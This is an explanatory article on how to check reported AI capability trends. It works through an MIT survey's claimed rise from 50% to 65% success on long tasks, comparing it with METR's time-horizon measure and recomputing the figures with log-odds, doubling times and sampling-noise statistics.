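# How to check a reported trend in AI capabilities, worked through on a claimed rise from 50% to 65% success

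## The claim and the two kinds of measurement behind it

An AI capability trend records how well successive models do on some kind of task. Forecasters and governments use such trends to judge what work AI systems will be able to do, and how soon. Trends for large language models (LLMs), the text-generating systems behind products such as ChatGPT, commonly track either the share of tasks that models complete or how long a task can be before models fail at it more often than they succeed. The published number depends on who chose the tasks, who judged the answers and which curve the researchers drew through the results. Readers can check much of this from the published papers alone.

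Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), of the MIT FutureTech research group, made a claim of the first form in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*. They posted it in March as a preprint, a paper that has not yet been peer reviewed. They estimated that in the second quarter of 2024 AI models succeeded at about 50% of tasks that take humans 3 to 4 hours, and at about 65% by the third quarter of 2025. The headline of their July revision is instead about shorter tasks and higher success rates.

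The title refers to two pictures of automation. In a "crashing wave", models quickly go from nearly always failing to nearly always succeeding on tasks of a certain length, while much longer tasks stay out of reach. In a "rising tide", success improves gradually on short and long tasks alike. Mertens and colleagues concluded that the rising tide describes most office-type work better, and the rise from 50% to 65% was their measure of how fast success was improving.

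The claimed rise took place over 15 months, a detail that is easily lost when people repeat the claim. Describing it as a 15-point rise "in a year" overstates the pace by a quarter, since an even pace would give 12 points in 12 months.

The dates are the models' release dates, not the dates they were tested. The survey opened on September 22, 2025, and covered 41 models released from June 2023 to August 2025, so workers rated answers from older and newer models with the same questionnaire. This is a strength of the design, because if one panel had rated models in 2024 and another in 2025, a change in what people expect from a good answer could have been mistaken for a change in the models.

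### The MIT survey, step by step

Mertens and colleagues took their tasks from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations and their tasks. The edition they used lists 18,786 tasks, many of them physical. They had GPT-4, an OpenAI model, estimate for each task whether an LLM could save at least 10% of the working time, and kept the 11,768 tasks (62.6%) that passed.

O\*NET describes each task in general terms, so the authors turned each one into concrete assignments, which they call task instances. They used GPT-5, a later OpenAI model, to write six instances per task, each describing a single work situation in about 150 words or fewer. They then used GPT-5 to keep only the instances that required only text, contained all the information needed to solve them, and covered a meaningful part of the original task.

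The filter's instructions illustrate the last condition with two examples. For a technical writer, drafting a user manual from a list of features covers 90–100% of the duty. For a home health aide who helps clients bathe, eat and dress, writing a procedure for helping them eat covers at most 10%. Failed instances were rewritten up to ten times, and 11,536 tasks with 69,216 instances remained. GPT-5 wrote the assignments and is also one of the 41 models tested, so the assignments may happen to suit it and its contemporaries.

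All 41 models received the same instructions and ran on default settings, with a limit of 700 words per answer. They worked from the prompt alone, so the study does not cover work that involves opening files, operating software or going back and forth with coworkers. Mertens and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

Human workers judged the models' answers. The researchers recruited them through Prolific, an online platform for study participants, and required them to live in the US and have at least six months' experience in the occupation. Each worker picked a task from a list for that occupation and confirmed that the instance was understandable, realistic and representative. The worker then rated answers from five of the 41 models, without knowing that AI had written them. The worker also reported how long the task would take a person, and the study has no other source for task length.

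The ratings run from 1 to 9 and express how a hypothetical manager would view the answer:

- 1 to 3: not useful, because the answer needs substantial or complete rework.
- 4 to 6: useful once a human has edited it.
- 7: usable as delivered, at the minimum quality the task requires.
- 8: usable as delivered, and about as good as an average worker's output.
- 9: usable as delivered, and better than an average worker's output.

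Mertens and colleagues counted a rating of 7 or more as a success, so a success in the 50% and 65% figures is a text that an experienced worker thought was at least good enough for a manager to accept without changes.

The March preprint drew on 17,205 ratings, or 3,441 sets at five per worker. After further data collection, the July revision has 60,845 ratings of answers to 12,078 instances from 6,648 O\*NET tasks. These ratings passed quality control. The researchers discarded and re-collected about 43% of the initial data because of failed attention checks, repetitive scores, implausible time estimates and similar signs of careless work.

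Mertens and colleagues estimated the trend over time using only the ratings of frontier models, which they define as the best performers of each period. These models account for 31,596 of the July ratings. The researchers fitted one curve to all these ratings, in which the chance of success depends on task length and the model's release date. Figures such as the 50% and the 65% are read off a curve of this kind at a given task length and two release dates. They are not tallies of passes and failures on a set of 3- to 4-hour tasks from each quarter. Still, the curve has plenty of data near that length, since the median task in the July sample takes 2.75 hours.

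### METR's timed tasks

The best-known trend of the second form comes from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which starts with a task suite, a fixed collection of tasks on which to compare models. The suite held 170 tasks from software engineering, machine learning and related work, and they varied widely in difficulty. One of the shortest is a multiple-choice question about which of four files is a shell script, which takes a person three seconds. A mid-length task, at 56 minutes, is to write a program that converts data from one format to another, inferring the conversion rules from examples. An eight-hour task is to speed up a trade-simulation tool by a factor of 30.

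METR (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks in January. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published a further update in November, with much longer and more open-ended tasks, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026).

For most tasks, METR paid professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to do the work and timed their attempts. They had about five years of relevant experience on average. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, which is less distorted by one very slow attempt than the ordinary mean. Where no reliable timings exist, METR uses estimates. In the original study, Kwa and colleagues had timings for 148 tasks and used researchers' estimates for 21.

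The AI side of the test is automatic. A model tries each task several times inside a harness, the software that gives it tools and manages its steps. Kwa and colleagues made about eight runs per task. METR now uses six, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its web page for new measurements. A program scores each run as a pass or a failure. For tasks that yield a graded score instead, METR sets a pass mark that represents human performance.

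The next step is a curve for each model separately. Kwa and colleagues model the chance of success as

p = σ(β · (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the model's 50% time horizon. When a task's length equals h, the bracket is zero and the formula gives a 50% chance of success. Kwa and colleagues then plotted the horizons of successive frontier models, on a logarithmic scale, against release date and fitted a straight line. Its slope corresponds to a doubling of the horizon every 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days.

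A time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take humans. It doesn't directly measure how long an AI system can run on its own, and according to METR, AI agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete. A model can also succeed at tasks longer than its horizon. OpenAI's o3 had a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes, but Kwa and colleagues saw it succeed at several tasks that take humans more than four hours. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* could therefore mislead readers when it loosely calls the horizon "the longest task that the model can complete", although the same page goes on to describe the method correctly.

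A 50% success rate at a given task length is an average, and a model's chance of success can vary widely between tasks of that length. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which has a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks between 90 minutes and 3 hours long, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Many reports use "reliability" for the success rate, but strictly it means how consistently a model succeeds when it repeats the same task. A model with a 50% success rate may be perfectly consistent on most of the tasks that make up the average. METR can measure this consistency because it repeats its runs, whereas the MIT survey has only one worker's rating of one answer per model for each instance.

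A horizon is also specific to a kind of task. In a January note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) estimated that horizons for mathematics were close to those for software, but that horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because models perceive screens poorly.

METR scores tasks automatically, so its results don't vary with a judge's mood or leniency, but its suite is limited to work that a program can check. Mertens and colleagues cover thousands of duties in nearly every part of the US economy, but rely on human opinions of both quality and task length. The MIT headline gives the change in success rate at a fixed task length, while METR's gives the change in task length at a fixed success rate.

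### The terms, on one small example

Both headlines are read from the same kind of curve, which two invented models can illustrate. Suppose model A attempts 100 tasks that each take a skilled human one hour, and completes 50. Its success rate, the share of attempts that count as successes, is 50% at a task length of one hour. It completes 88 of 100 six-minute tasks and 12 of 100 ten-hour tasks.

Percentages are awkward for describing this decline because they cannot go above 100 or below 0, so they flatten out at both ends. Statisticians use log-odds instead. The odds of success are p/(1 − p), the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. At 50% the odds are 1 and the log-odds are 0. At 88% the log-odds are about +2, and at 12% about −2. Model A's log-odds thus fall by 2 each time the task becomes ten times longer, and this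 fall is called the slope. Model A's S-shaped success curve, the logistic curve that both research groups fit, becomes a straight line when success is plotted as log-odds rather than percentages against the logarithm of task length.

Now suppose that the developer releases model B six months later, and that its log-odds are 0.6 higher at every length.

| Task length | Model A: log-odds | Model A: success rate | Model B: log-odds | Model B: success rate |
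|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 2.0 | 88% | 2.6 | 93% |
| 1 hour | 0.0 | 50% | 0.6 | 65% |
| 2 hours | −0.6 | 35% | 0.0 | 50% |
| 10 hours | −2.0 | 12% | −1.4 | 20% |

The time horizon is the task length at which the fitted success rate equals a stated level. At the 50% level, it is one hour for model A and two hours for model B. The doubling time, the calendar time in which the horizon doubles, is then six months, although a real estimate needs a trend line through many models. The same improvement from A to B can be reported as either "success on one-hour tasks rose from 50% to 65%" or "the time horizon doubled in six months".

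The horizon is shorter when the required success rate is higher. An 80% success rate corresponds to odds of 4, or log-odds of about 1.39. Model A reaches that level on tasks of about 12 minutes, a fifth of its 50% horizon. The gap is realistic for software tasks, for which Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

The table also shows that a uniform gain in log-odds looks uneven in percentage points. Model B gains 15 points on one-hour tasks but only 5 on six-minute tasks, where model A had little room left to improve. A given gain in log-odds adds the most percentage points near 50%, so a headline that starts there makes the progress look as large as possible.

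### What a checker asks

Six questions follow from the way researchers produce such numbers. They start with the one that needs the least information.

1. Do the reported numbers agree with one another? A paper that gives a start value, an end value, a yearly rate and a fitted curve has given the same fact several times, and arithmetic can show whether the versions match.

2. Is the change larger than sampling noise? Five ratings from one worker share that worker's leniency, so 17,205 ratings hold less information than 17,205 independent judgments would.

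3. Were the tasks, the models and the test conditions the same at both ends? A revised task suite, a better harness or a different choice of frontier models can move a trend while the models' abilities stay where they were.

4. What counted as success, and where did the task lengths come from? The MIT figures would be lower with a threshold of 8 instead of 7, and they depend on workers' own guesses about time.

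5. Does the fitted curve carry the conclusion? When success hardly falls with task length, a small rise in the success rate turns into an enormous rise in the time horizon, and the doubling time shrinks to match.

6. How much should a surprising result change one's mind? That depends on how probable the claim was beforehand, and on how likely the same numbers would have been if it were false.

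## Do the reported numbers agree with one another?

The cheapest check takes a calculator and the study's own tables. Researchers who fit a trend usually publish the fitted numbers, called coefficients, and the success rates and doubling times they quote should follow from these. In an appendix to the March preprint, Mertens and colleagues list three coefficients for their frontier models. As a formula, they read:

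log-odds of success = 0.650 − 0.387 · log10(minutes) + 0.369 · (years since January 2023)

The curve's slope is 0.387, and 0.650 sets its overall height. The yearly trend is 0.369, which means that a model released one year later has log-odds of success 0.369 higher at any task length.

### Recomputing the 50% and the 65%

The formula takes a task length and a date. The middle of the headline's range is 3.5 hours, or 210 minutes, and the base-10 logarithm of 210 is 2.322. The middle of 2024-Q2 is 1.37 years after the start of January 2023, and the middle of 2025-Q3 is 2.62 years after.

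| Step | Mid-2024-Q2 | Mid-2025-Q3 |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.650 | 0.650 |
| Task length: −0.387 × 2.322 | −0.899 | −0.899 |
| Release date: 0.369 × 1.37 or 2.62 | +0.506 | +0.967 |
| Log-odds | 0.257 | 0.718 |
| Success rate: 1/(1 + e^(−log-odds)) | 56% | 67% |

The fit gives a rise of 11 percentage points over 15 months, compared with 15 points in the headline. The headline's "about 65%" is a fair rounding of the fitted 67%, but "about 50%" is too low for a fitted value of 56%. Rounded to the nearest five points, the fitted rise is from 55% to 65%. Rounding in the coefficients could change these results by less than a tenth of a point, which is too little to matter here.

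The calculation assumes that task length is in minutes and that the date is the middle of the quarter. The appendix table doesn't state the unit, so minutes is inferred from how well the results fit. The March text gives success rates for 2025-Q3 from 79% down to 60%. Under these assumptions, the formula gives the same two values for tasks of five minutes and 24 hours, the range over which the preprint describes the pace of progress. With hours instead of minutes, it would give 88% and 75%.

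The other assumption, the use of mid-quarter dates, makes little difference. Using the first day of each quarter gives a rise from 55% to 66%, and using the last day gives a rise from 58% to 68%. Moving the task length to either end of the 3- to 4-hour range shifts the results by at most one percentage point. No combination of these choices brings the starting value below 55%.

Even if 50% is only a round starting point, the fitted trend is too slow to reach 65% in 15 months. Over that time it adds 0.369 × 1.25 = 0.461 to the log-odds, which raises a success rate of 50% to about 61%. Going from 50% to 65% requires a gain of 0.619, or 0.495 a year. That is a third faster than the fitted trend and about 3.3 standard errors above it (the standard error is the typical size of the error in an estimate due to sampling chance). The trend's reported uncertainty is therefore too small to explain the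 difference.

Measured in time, the gap is about eight months. It runs from early September 2023, when frontier models reached 50% on 3.5-hour tasks according to the formula, to the middle of 2024-Q2.

### The preprint's other figures

The same formula can run in the other direction and turn a success rate into a task length:

log10(minutes) = (0.650 + 0.369 · years − log-odds) / 0.387

At 50% success the log-odds are zero, so for the middle of 2024-Q2 the right-hand side is 1.156/0.387 = 2.99, which corresponds to about 970 minutes, or 16 hours. The March preprint gives three hours. The table compares this figure and other statements in the preprint with the values calculated from its coefficients for the middle of each quarter.

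| Quantity | As stated in March | From the March coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| Success on 3- to 4-hour tasks, 2024-Q2 | about 50% | 56% |
| Success on 3- to 4-hour tasks, 2025-Q3 | about 65% | 67% |
| Task length at 50% success, 2024-Q2 | 3 hours (elsewhere 3 to 4) | 16 hours |
| Task length at 50% success, 2024-Q3 | about a day | 28 hours |
| Task length at 50% success, 2025-Q3 | 1 week | 250 hours, or about 10 days |
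| Task length at 70% success, 2024-Q2 | 1 minute | 6 minutes |
| Task length at 70% success, 2025-Q3 | 1 hour | 1.6 hours |

The large discrepancies are all in 2024-Q2, where the stated task lengths are too short by a factor of five or six. The later values are roughly right.

The problem is also visible without the coefficients. Mertens and colleagues state a doubling time of 3.8 months, which would make the time horizon grow about 15-fold in 15 months. But they also report that the task length for 70% success rose from one minute to one hour in those 15 months, a 60-fold increase that would need a doubling every 2.5 months. They report that the task length for 50% success rose from three hours in 2024-Q2 to about a day in 2024-Q3. If a day means 24 hours, that is three doublings in three months.

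The step from "3- to 4-hour tasks" to "1-week tasks" is less clear because it depends on how long a week is. The study's charts mark eight hours and one day as separate lengths, so a day is 24 hours and a week is presumably 168. That would mean the horizon grew 48-fold, doubling every 2.7 months. If the week is a 40-hour working week, the horizon grew 11-fold and doubled every 4.3 months, which is not far from 3.8. But the 168-hour week fits the rest of the preprint better. At a slope of 0.387, a 48-fold longer horizon corresponds to a rise from 50% to 66% at a fixed task length, close to the headline figure of 65%. The headline and the "1-week" statement therefore look like the same claim in two forms, with the same starting point.

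Mertens and colleagues also report the yearly gain inconsistently. In their list of findings, they call a rise of 8 to 11 percentage points "annual", but in the results section of the March version, they give the same 8 to 11 points as the rise over the whole period from 2024-Q2 to 2025-Q3. With their coefficients, the formula gives a gain over those 15 months of about 9 points for five-minute tasks and 11 points for 24-hour tasks, which is 7 to 9 points a year. So the range describes the whole period, and calling it "annual" inflates the pace by a quarter. The faster version reached the public in Fortune's *MIT finds AI mostly produces minimally sufficient work* (2026), which reported a rise of "up to 11 percentage points each year".

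The headline rise is 15 points over the period, or 12 points a year. Both figures are above 11, so the rise is outside this range under either reading.

Some of the numbers are consistent with one another. The doubling time of 3.8 months follows from the coefficients, as shown below. The forecast that models will succeed at most text-based tasks 80% to 95% of the time by 2029 also roughly follows from them. For the start of that year, the formula gives 84% on 24-hour tasks and 93% on five-minute tasks. The forecast therefore doesn't depend on the doubtful 50%, but it does assume that the trend continues and that a logistic curve is the right shape.

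### Where the 50% may have come from

The most likely explanation is that the starting values came from a different fit, but this is a conjecture. Mertens and colleagues fitted one pooled trend to all the frontier models and a separate curve for each quarter. A quarterly curve uses only the ratings of models released in those three months, so it can lie well above or below the pooled trend. If the 2024-Q2 curve lay low, it could give 50% at three hours where the pooled fit gives 57%. That would explain why the 2024-Q2 values in the table are off and the later ones are close.

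Readers can test this conjecture in the preprint's chart of success over time, which shows the pooled trend as lines and the quarterly estimates as squares. If it is right, the squares for 2024-Q2 lie clearly below the lines, and the one for tasks of three to four hours is near 50%. If the squares lie on the lines, the error has some other source.

If the conjecture is right, the 50% is a legitimate but noisier estimate, and it would be a mistake to combine it with numbers from the pooled fit, such as the doubling time. A low quarter at the start of a series makes the rise to any later quarter look larger, which is the reason to fit a line through all the quarters.

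The version history gives this some support. In the July revision, Mertens and colleagues describe the quarterly fits as more flexible but less precise, and say they base their interpretation on the pooled fit. They also say explicitly that the new starting value comes from the model's predictions.

Two other explanations do worse, at least on the July data. One is that the headline describes all 41 models instead of the frontier. At 3.5 hours, the revision's fit to all the ratings gives 54% in 2024-Q2 and 65% in 2025-Q3. This matches the headline's 65% but is four points above its starting figure of 50%. The other is that the slope changed over time, which the pooled fit doesn't allow. The authors tried a version with a changing slope, and at 3.5 hours its results match those of the simpler fit to the nearest point.

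### The July revision

The revision rests on more than three times as many ratings, and its coefficients are somewhat different:

log-odds of success = 0.438 − 0.308 · log10(minutes) + 0.411 · (years since January 2023)

In the new headline, frontier models reached a 60% success rate on tasks of roughly 1.5 hours by 2024-Q2. This time the coefficients agree with the headline. For 90-minute tasks, the formula gives log-odds of 0.399 (a 60% success rate) in mid-2024-Q2 and 0.913 (71%) in mid-2025-Q3.

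A reader who sees only the two headlines might think that the extra data changed the result a good deal. The coefficients suggest otherwise.

| | March preprint | July revision |
|---|---|---|
| Task length in the headline | 3 to 4 hours | about 1.5 hours |
| Success at 1.5 hours, recomputed | 60% to 70% | 60% to 71% |
| Success at 3.5 hours, recomputed | 56% to 67% | 57% to 69% |
| Stated doubling time | 3.8 months | 2.7 months |
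| Stated time for the failure rate to halve | 2.4 to 3.2 years | 2.19 to 2.76 years |
| 50% time horizon, recomputed | 16 to 250 hours | 30 to 1,400 hours |

At both task lengths, the two fits differ by no more than about two points, so the March data would have supported almost the same headline as July's. Most of the apparent change comes from the choice of task length and the correction of the starting value. Neither set of coefficients supports the reported rise from 50% to 65%, a figure its authors have replaced.

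In the last row, however, the 50% time horizon for 2025-Q3 is more than five times as long in July as in March, although the success rates hardly changed. To explain this, we first need to know how the units convert.

### From log-odds to percentage points

Mertens and colleagues derive the conversion in their methods section. A constant yearly trend in the log-odds multiplies the odds of success by the same factor every year. With a trend of 0.369 the factor is e^0.369, or about 1.45. The gain in the success rate p, by contrast, depends on where p stands:

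yearly gain in success rate ≈ trend × p × (1 − p)

The yearly gain is largest at p = 50%, where p × (1 − p) equals one quarter, so it cannot exceed a quarter of the trend's size. That limit is 9.2 points a year for March (0.369/4) and 10.3 points a year for July.

This gives a quick test. The March headline implies a gain of 12 points a year, which a trend of 0.369 cannot produce at any task length. The "annual" gain of 11 points fails for the same reason. At a success rate of 90%, p × (1 − p) is 0.09, and the March trend adds only about 3 points a year. So a slowdown in percentage points near the top of the scale is not evidence that progress in log-odds has slowed.

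### From log-odds to doubling times

For the doubling time, hold the success rate fixed and let the task length grow. A year of progress raises the log-odds by the trend. A longer task lowers them by the slope for every tenfold increase in length. The two cancel when log10 of the task length grows by trend/slope per year. Doubling a length raises its log10 by log10(2), or 0.301, so

doubling time in years = 0.301 × slope / trend

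The required success rate drops out of the formula, so under this model the doubling time is the same at 50% as at 80%. The formula gives 0.301 × 0.387/0.369 = 0.316 years (3.8 months) with the March coefficients and 0.226 years (2.7 months) with the July coefficients, both of which match the stated values.

The slope is in the numerator, so a flatter curve has a shorter doubling time even if models improve no faster. The MIT curve is very flat. MIT Sloan, the university's business school, reports in its summary of the enlarged study that success falls by only six or seven percentage points when a task is ten times longer. The slope is much steeper for METR's software tasks, where Mertens and colleagues re-estimated it at 1.08. At that slope, a model that succeeds on 60% of one-hour tasks would succeed on about 34% of ten-hour tasks.

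The next table keeps the progress the same and varies only the slope. The middle column uses the July trend of 0.411 a year. The right-hand column shows how many times longer the horizon becomes when success at a fixed task length rises from 50% to 65%, a gain of 0.619 in log-odds. This multiple is 10^(0.619/slope).

| Slope | Doubling time at a trend of 0.411 | Horizon growth for a rise from 50% to 65% |
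|---|---|---|
| 0.308 (MIT, July) | 2.7 months | about 100-fold |
| 0.387 (MIT, March) | 3.4 months | 40-fold |
| 1.08 (METR's data, re-estimated) | 9.5 months | 3.7-fold |
| 2 (invented models A and B) | 17.6 months | 2-fold |

The same 15-point rise can therefore appear as a horizon nearly four times longer or one a hundred times longer, and both numbers are calculated correctly. When task length has little effect on whether a model succeeds, the success curve is flat, so a small rise in success moves the 50% point to much longer tasks.

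This also explains the jump between the two versions of the study. The July slope is a fifth flatter than the March slope, and the trend is a little faster. These changes shift the success rate at 3.5 hours, in the middle of the data, by one or two percentage points. But they move the 50% horizon for mid-2025-Q3 from about 250 hours to about 1,400. Only 1% of the tasks in the survey are longer than about five days, so the 50% horizon is outside the range of the data. On the July curve, the 80% horizon is under three minutes. Any one of these horizons on its own will badly mislead a reader about what the models can do.

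Suppose, as an extreme case, that the slope is 0.05 and the trend is 0.05 a year. A model at 50% would improve to only 51.2% in a year, but its horizon would grow tenfold, with a doubling time of 3.6 months. By this measure, it would be improving faster than the frontier models in the March preprint.

Mertens and colleagues themselves warn that an almost flat curve that shifts up very slightly would have an extremely short doubling time, even though the shift means practically no additional automation. For this reason they prefer to measure the speed of progress by the change in success rates over time. The warning was in a footnote in March and is in the main text of the July revision.

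The March preprint nevertheless uses doubling times to compare its results with METR's, and places its own rate of improvement at the upper end of existing estimates. Converting METR's trend to log-odds casts doubt on that placement. At a slope of 1.08, METR's original doubling time of 207 days corresponds to a gain of about 0.57 in log-odds a year, which is faster than the 0.369 in the March preprint and the 0.411 in the July revision. The comparison is rough, since METR's trend goes back to models from 2019 and the MIT survey starts with models from 2023. Still, once the effect of the slope is removed, these figures don't support the claim that AI is improving faster on ordinary office work than on software tasks.

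The slope of 1.08 may even be too low for this purpose. A single model's curve needs a slope of around 2 to produce the four- to sixfold gap that Kwa and colleagues found between 50% and 80% horizons. The slopes probably differ because one curve fitted to models of very different ability is flatter than each model's own curve. At a slope of 2, METR's trend would correspond to a rise of more than 1.0 a year in log-odds.

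### Failure rates that halve

The authors offer one more measure, the time in which the failure rate halves. Failure is 1 − p, and under a constant trend in log-odds it shrinks each year by a fraction of about trend × p. This gives

halving time in years ≈ 0.693 / (trend × p)

where 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2. The slope doesn't appear in this formula, and its only influence is through p. On 1.5-hour tasks, for example, the July fit has failures falling from 40% to 29% in 15 months. At that rate they halve in about 2.6 years, which is within the stated range of 2.19 to 2.76 years. The ends of that range correspond to success rates of 77% and 61%.

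The March preprint thus reports a doubling time of 3.8 months and a halving time of 2.4 to 3.2 years for the same trend. A writer can make AI progress sound dramatic or modest by choosing which figure to quote. The halving time is closer to what an employer would experience, because it tracks how often the answer to a given task is unusable as delivered.

The halving time gets shorter as p rises, however, even when the log-odds rise at a constant rate. With the March coefficients, failures on 24-hour tasks were halving every 3.9 years in the middle of 2024-Q2 and every 3.1 years in the middle of 2025-Q3. As p approaches 100%, the halving time approaches 0.693/0.369, or about 1.9 years.

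A range of halving times can also hide an error in a single figure. If success on 3.5-hour tasks had risen from 50% to 65%, failures would have fallen from 50% to 35%, halving every 2.4 years. That is within the preprint's range of 2.4 to 3.2 years, but the 2.4-year figure is for five-minute tasks. For 3.5-hour tasks, the March coefficients give about 3.0 years.

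## Is the change larger than sampling noise?

Each published estimate comes from a limited set of tasks, and a different set would have given a somewhat different number. The calculations so far leave out this variation, which is called sampling noise. A reported rise is evidence of better models only if it is clearly larger than the noise.

### How many tasks a rise from 50% to 65% needs

Suppose that two models succeed on 50% and 65% of their tasks, and that each model attempts n tasks once. Suppose also that the tasks are independent, so that the result on one doesn't help to predict the result on another. A success rate p then has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). For the difference between two separate samples, the squares of the standard errors add up:

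standard error of the rise = √((0.50 × 0.50 + 0.65 × 0.35)/n) = √(0.4775/n)

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate. By convention, a rise is statistically significant when this interval excludes zero. An observed rise of 15 points meets that standard if each model was tested on at least 82 tasks.

A study of that size could still easily miss a true rise of 15 points. The observed rise will be smaller than 15 points about half the time, and the interval will then usually include zero. Statisticians call the chance of detecting a real change the power of a study, and they usually aim for at least 80%. For a rise from 50% to 65%, that takes 167 tasks per model.

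| Tasks per model | 95% interval around a 15-point rise | Chance of detecting a true 15-point rise |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | ±25 points | 22% |
| 50 | ±19 points | 34% |
| 82 | ±15 points | 50% |
| 167 | ±10 points | 80% |
| 500 | ±6 points | over 99% |

With 30 tasks per model, the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from −10 to +40 points, so the data are consistent with either a decline or a rise to 90%. The number of tasks needed to detect a change grows with the inverse square of its size, so a rise half as large needs about four times as many tasks.

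### Testing both models on the same tasks

These numbers are for two separate sets of tasks. A study needs fewer when both models attempt the same ones. Suppose models A and B each attempt the same 100 tasks, with these results:

| | B succeeds | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A succeeds | 45 | 5 |
| A fails | 20 | 30 |

Of 100 tasks, model A completes 50 and model B completes 65. Model B completes 20 tasks that A failed and fails 5 that A completed. The other 75 tasks don't show which model is better, since both models had the same result on each.

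If the models were equally good, each of the 25 remaining tasks would be as likely to favor A as B. A split at least as uneven as 20 to 5 would occur only 0.4% of the time. This calculation is called McNemar's test. If the same success rates had come from two separate sets of 100 tasks, a difference this large would occur by chance about 3% of the time.

The standard error also shrinks. For paired results it is √((0.20 + 0.05 − 0.15²)/n), or √(0.2275/n). The 15-point rise is then significant with 39 tasks instead of 82 per model, and 80 tasks give 80% power. Fewer tasks are needed because those that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other. If the models' results were unrelated, B would gain about 32 tasks and lose about 17, and the standard error would be the same as for separate samples.

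Checking whether error bars overlap, a common way to compare two models, is too strict when both models attempted the same tasks. METR runs its models on one task suite. In reply to complaints about the wide intervals on METR's chart, one of its researchers said that much of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks, which affects all models, so the differences between models are generally significant. The published intervals can't confirm this, because METR calculates them separately for each model. To find the uncertainty of a difference, an analyst needs the results for individual tasks and has to draw the same random selection of tasks for both models.

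### Five ratings from one worker

Many studies break the assumption of independence. In the MIT survey, a lenient worker may pass all five answers and a strict one may fail them all. This dependence is called clustering, and the design effect measures its cost:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of ratings per cluster, and ρ (the intraclass correlation) measures how similar ratings within a cluster are. Five ratings from one worker are as informative as five from different workers when ρ = 0, but only as informative as one rating when ρ = 1, because the worker then gives all five answers the same verdict. Dividing the sample size by the design effect gives the number of independent ratings that would be equally informative.

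Mertens and colleagues allow for clustering in their standard errors, so a reader can estimate ρ from the March results. For all 41 models together, they report a standard error of 0.029 for the slope. Given the spread of task lengths in the survey, independent ratings would have produced a standard error of about 0.0215. The design effect is the square of the ratio between the two, about 1.8. With m = 5, that means ρ is about 0.2. For estimating the slope, the 17,205 ratings are therefore equivalent to about 9,500 independent ones. In the worst case, with ρ = 1, they would be equivalent to 3,441, one for each set of five.

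The design effect depends on what is being estimated. All five ratings in a set share one task length, so clustering makes the estimate of how success depends on length less precise. But the five answers come from different models, often of different ages. A lenient worker raises the scores of older and newer models alike, so much of this effect cancels out in the estimated trend over time. In that respect, the survey has some of the advantages of a paired test.

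### Many ratings, few models

The March trend is estimated from the 8,953 ratings of frontier models. The estimate is 0.369 log-odds a year with a standard error of 0.038, so the 95% interval is 0.29 to 0.44. On 3.5-hour tasks, that interval corresponds to a gain of about 9 to 13 percentage points over the 15 months, so rating noise is very unlikely to explain the whole rise. The July revision has 31,596 frontier ratings, which should roughly halve the standard error.

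The small number of models is a more serious limit. The March frontier list names 20 models, but only three for 2024-Q2: Claude Opus 3, GPT-4 and Qwen 2 72B. The first two came out before that quarter but were still among the best, so a quarterly estimate can include older models as well as new releases. With an average of 420 ratings per model, the three have about 1,260 ratings, enough to measure their average success rate to within about 3 points.

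More ratings would measure these three models more precisely, but they wouldn't show how typical the three are of their generation. Suppose models of the same generation vary with a standard deviation of 5 points, an invented but moderate figure. The average of three models then has a standard error of 2.9 points from this variation alone, or about ±6 points at 95% confidence, however many ratings are collected.

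The trend across all quarters depends less on these three models, but the problem still affects it. Given the same 5-point spread and the release dates of the 20 models, the trend's standard error would rise from 0.038 to about 0.09, and the interval for the 15-month gain would widen from 9–13 points to about 6–16 points. The interval would still exclude zero, but the pace of improvement would be much less certain.

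If a claim is only about these 20 models, its margin of error needs to cover only the rating noise. A claim about the pace of AI progress treats the models as examples of a wider process, so its margin of error must also reflect how many models were tested. Mertens and colleagues cluster their standard errors by survey participant, so their published intervals apply only to claims about these 20 models.

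They repeated the analysis with a stricter definition of the frontier and found similar results. But under that definition, 2024-Q2 has one model, Qwen 2 72B, and 2025-Q3 has two, Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5. Comparing only these two quarters can't separate general progress from the peculiarities of three models.

### The most extreme of 22 slopes

The survey is much less precise for individual occupations. In March, Mertens and colleagues split the 17,205 ratings into 22 job families and estimated a coefficient for how success depends on task length in each. A negative coefficient means success falls as tasks get longer. The highest and lowest coefficients moved much closer to the middle in the July revision, which has more data.

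| Job family | March ratings | March coefficient | 95% interval | July coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal care and service | 485 | −0.93 | −1.46 to −0.40 | −0.39 |
| Farming, fishing and forestry | 40 | +0.72 | −0.83 to +2.27 | +0.21 |

The farming estimate came from eight sets of five ratings. The point estimate implied that models do better on longer farming tasks, but the interval was wide enough to include a steep decline with task length. Personal care had a clearer result, and in March the authors called it a notable exception to their finding that task length matters little.

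Some shrinking was to be expected, because the largest of many estimates is usually large partly by luck. The personal care coefficient was 2.6 standard errors from the weighted average of all 22. For a single family chosen in advance, a gap that large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. Among 22 families, there is about a one-in-five chance that at least one will be that far from the average, even if task length matters equally in all of them.

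A similar calculation for the whole table takes each family's distance from the weighted average in standard errors, squares it, and adds up the 22 squares. If the true slopes were all the same, the sum would average 21. The March table gives about 22.5, so the data fit a single common slope about as well as one could expect, although Mertens and colleagues wrote that the slopes differ sharply across job families. There may still be real differences that the samples were too small to reveal.

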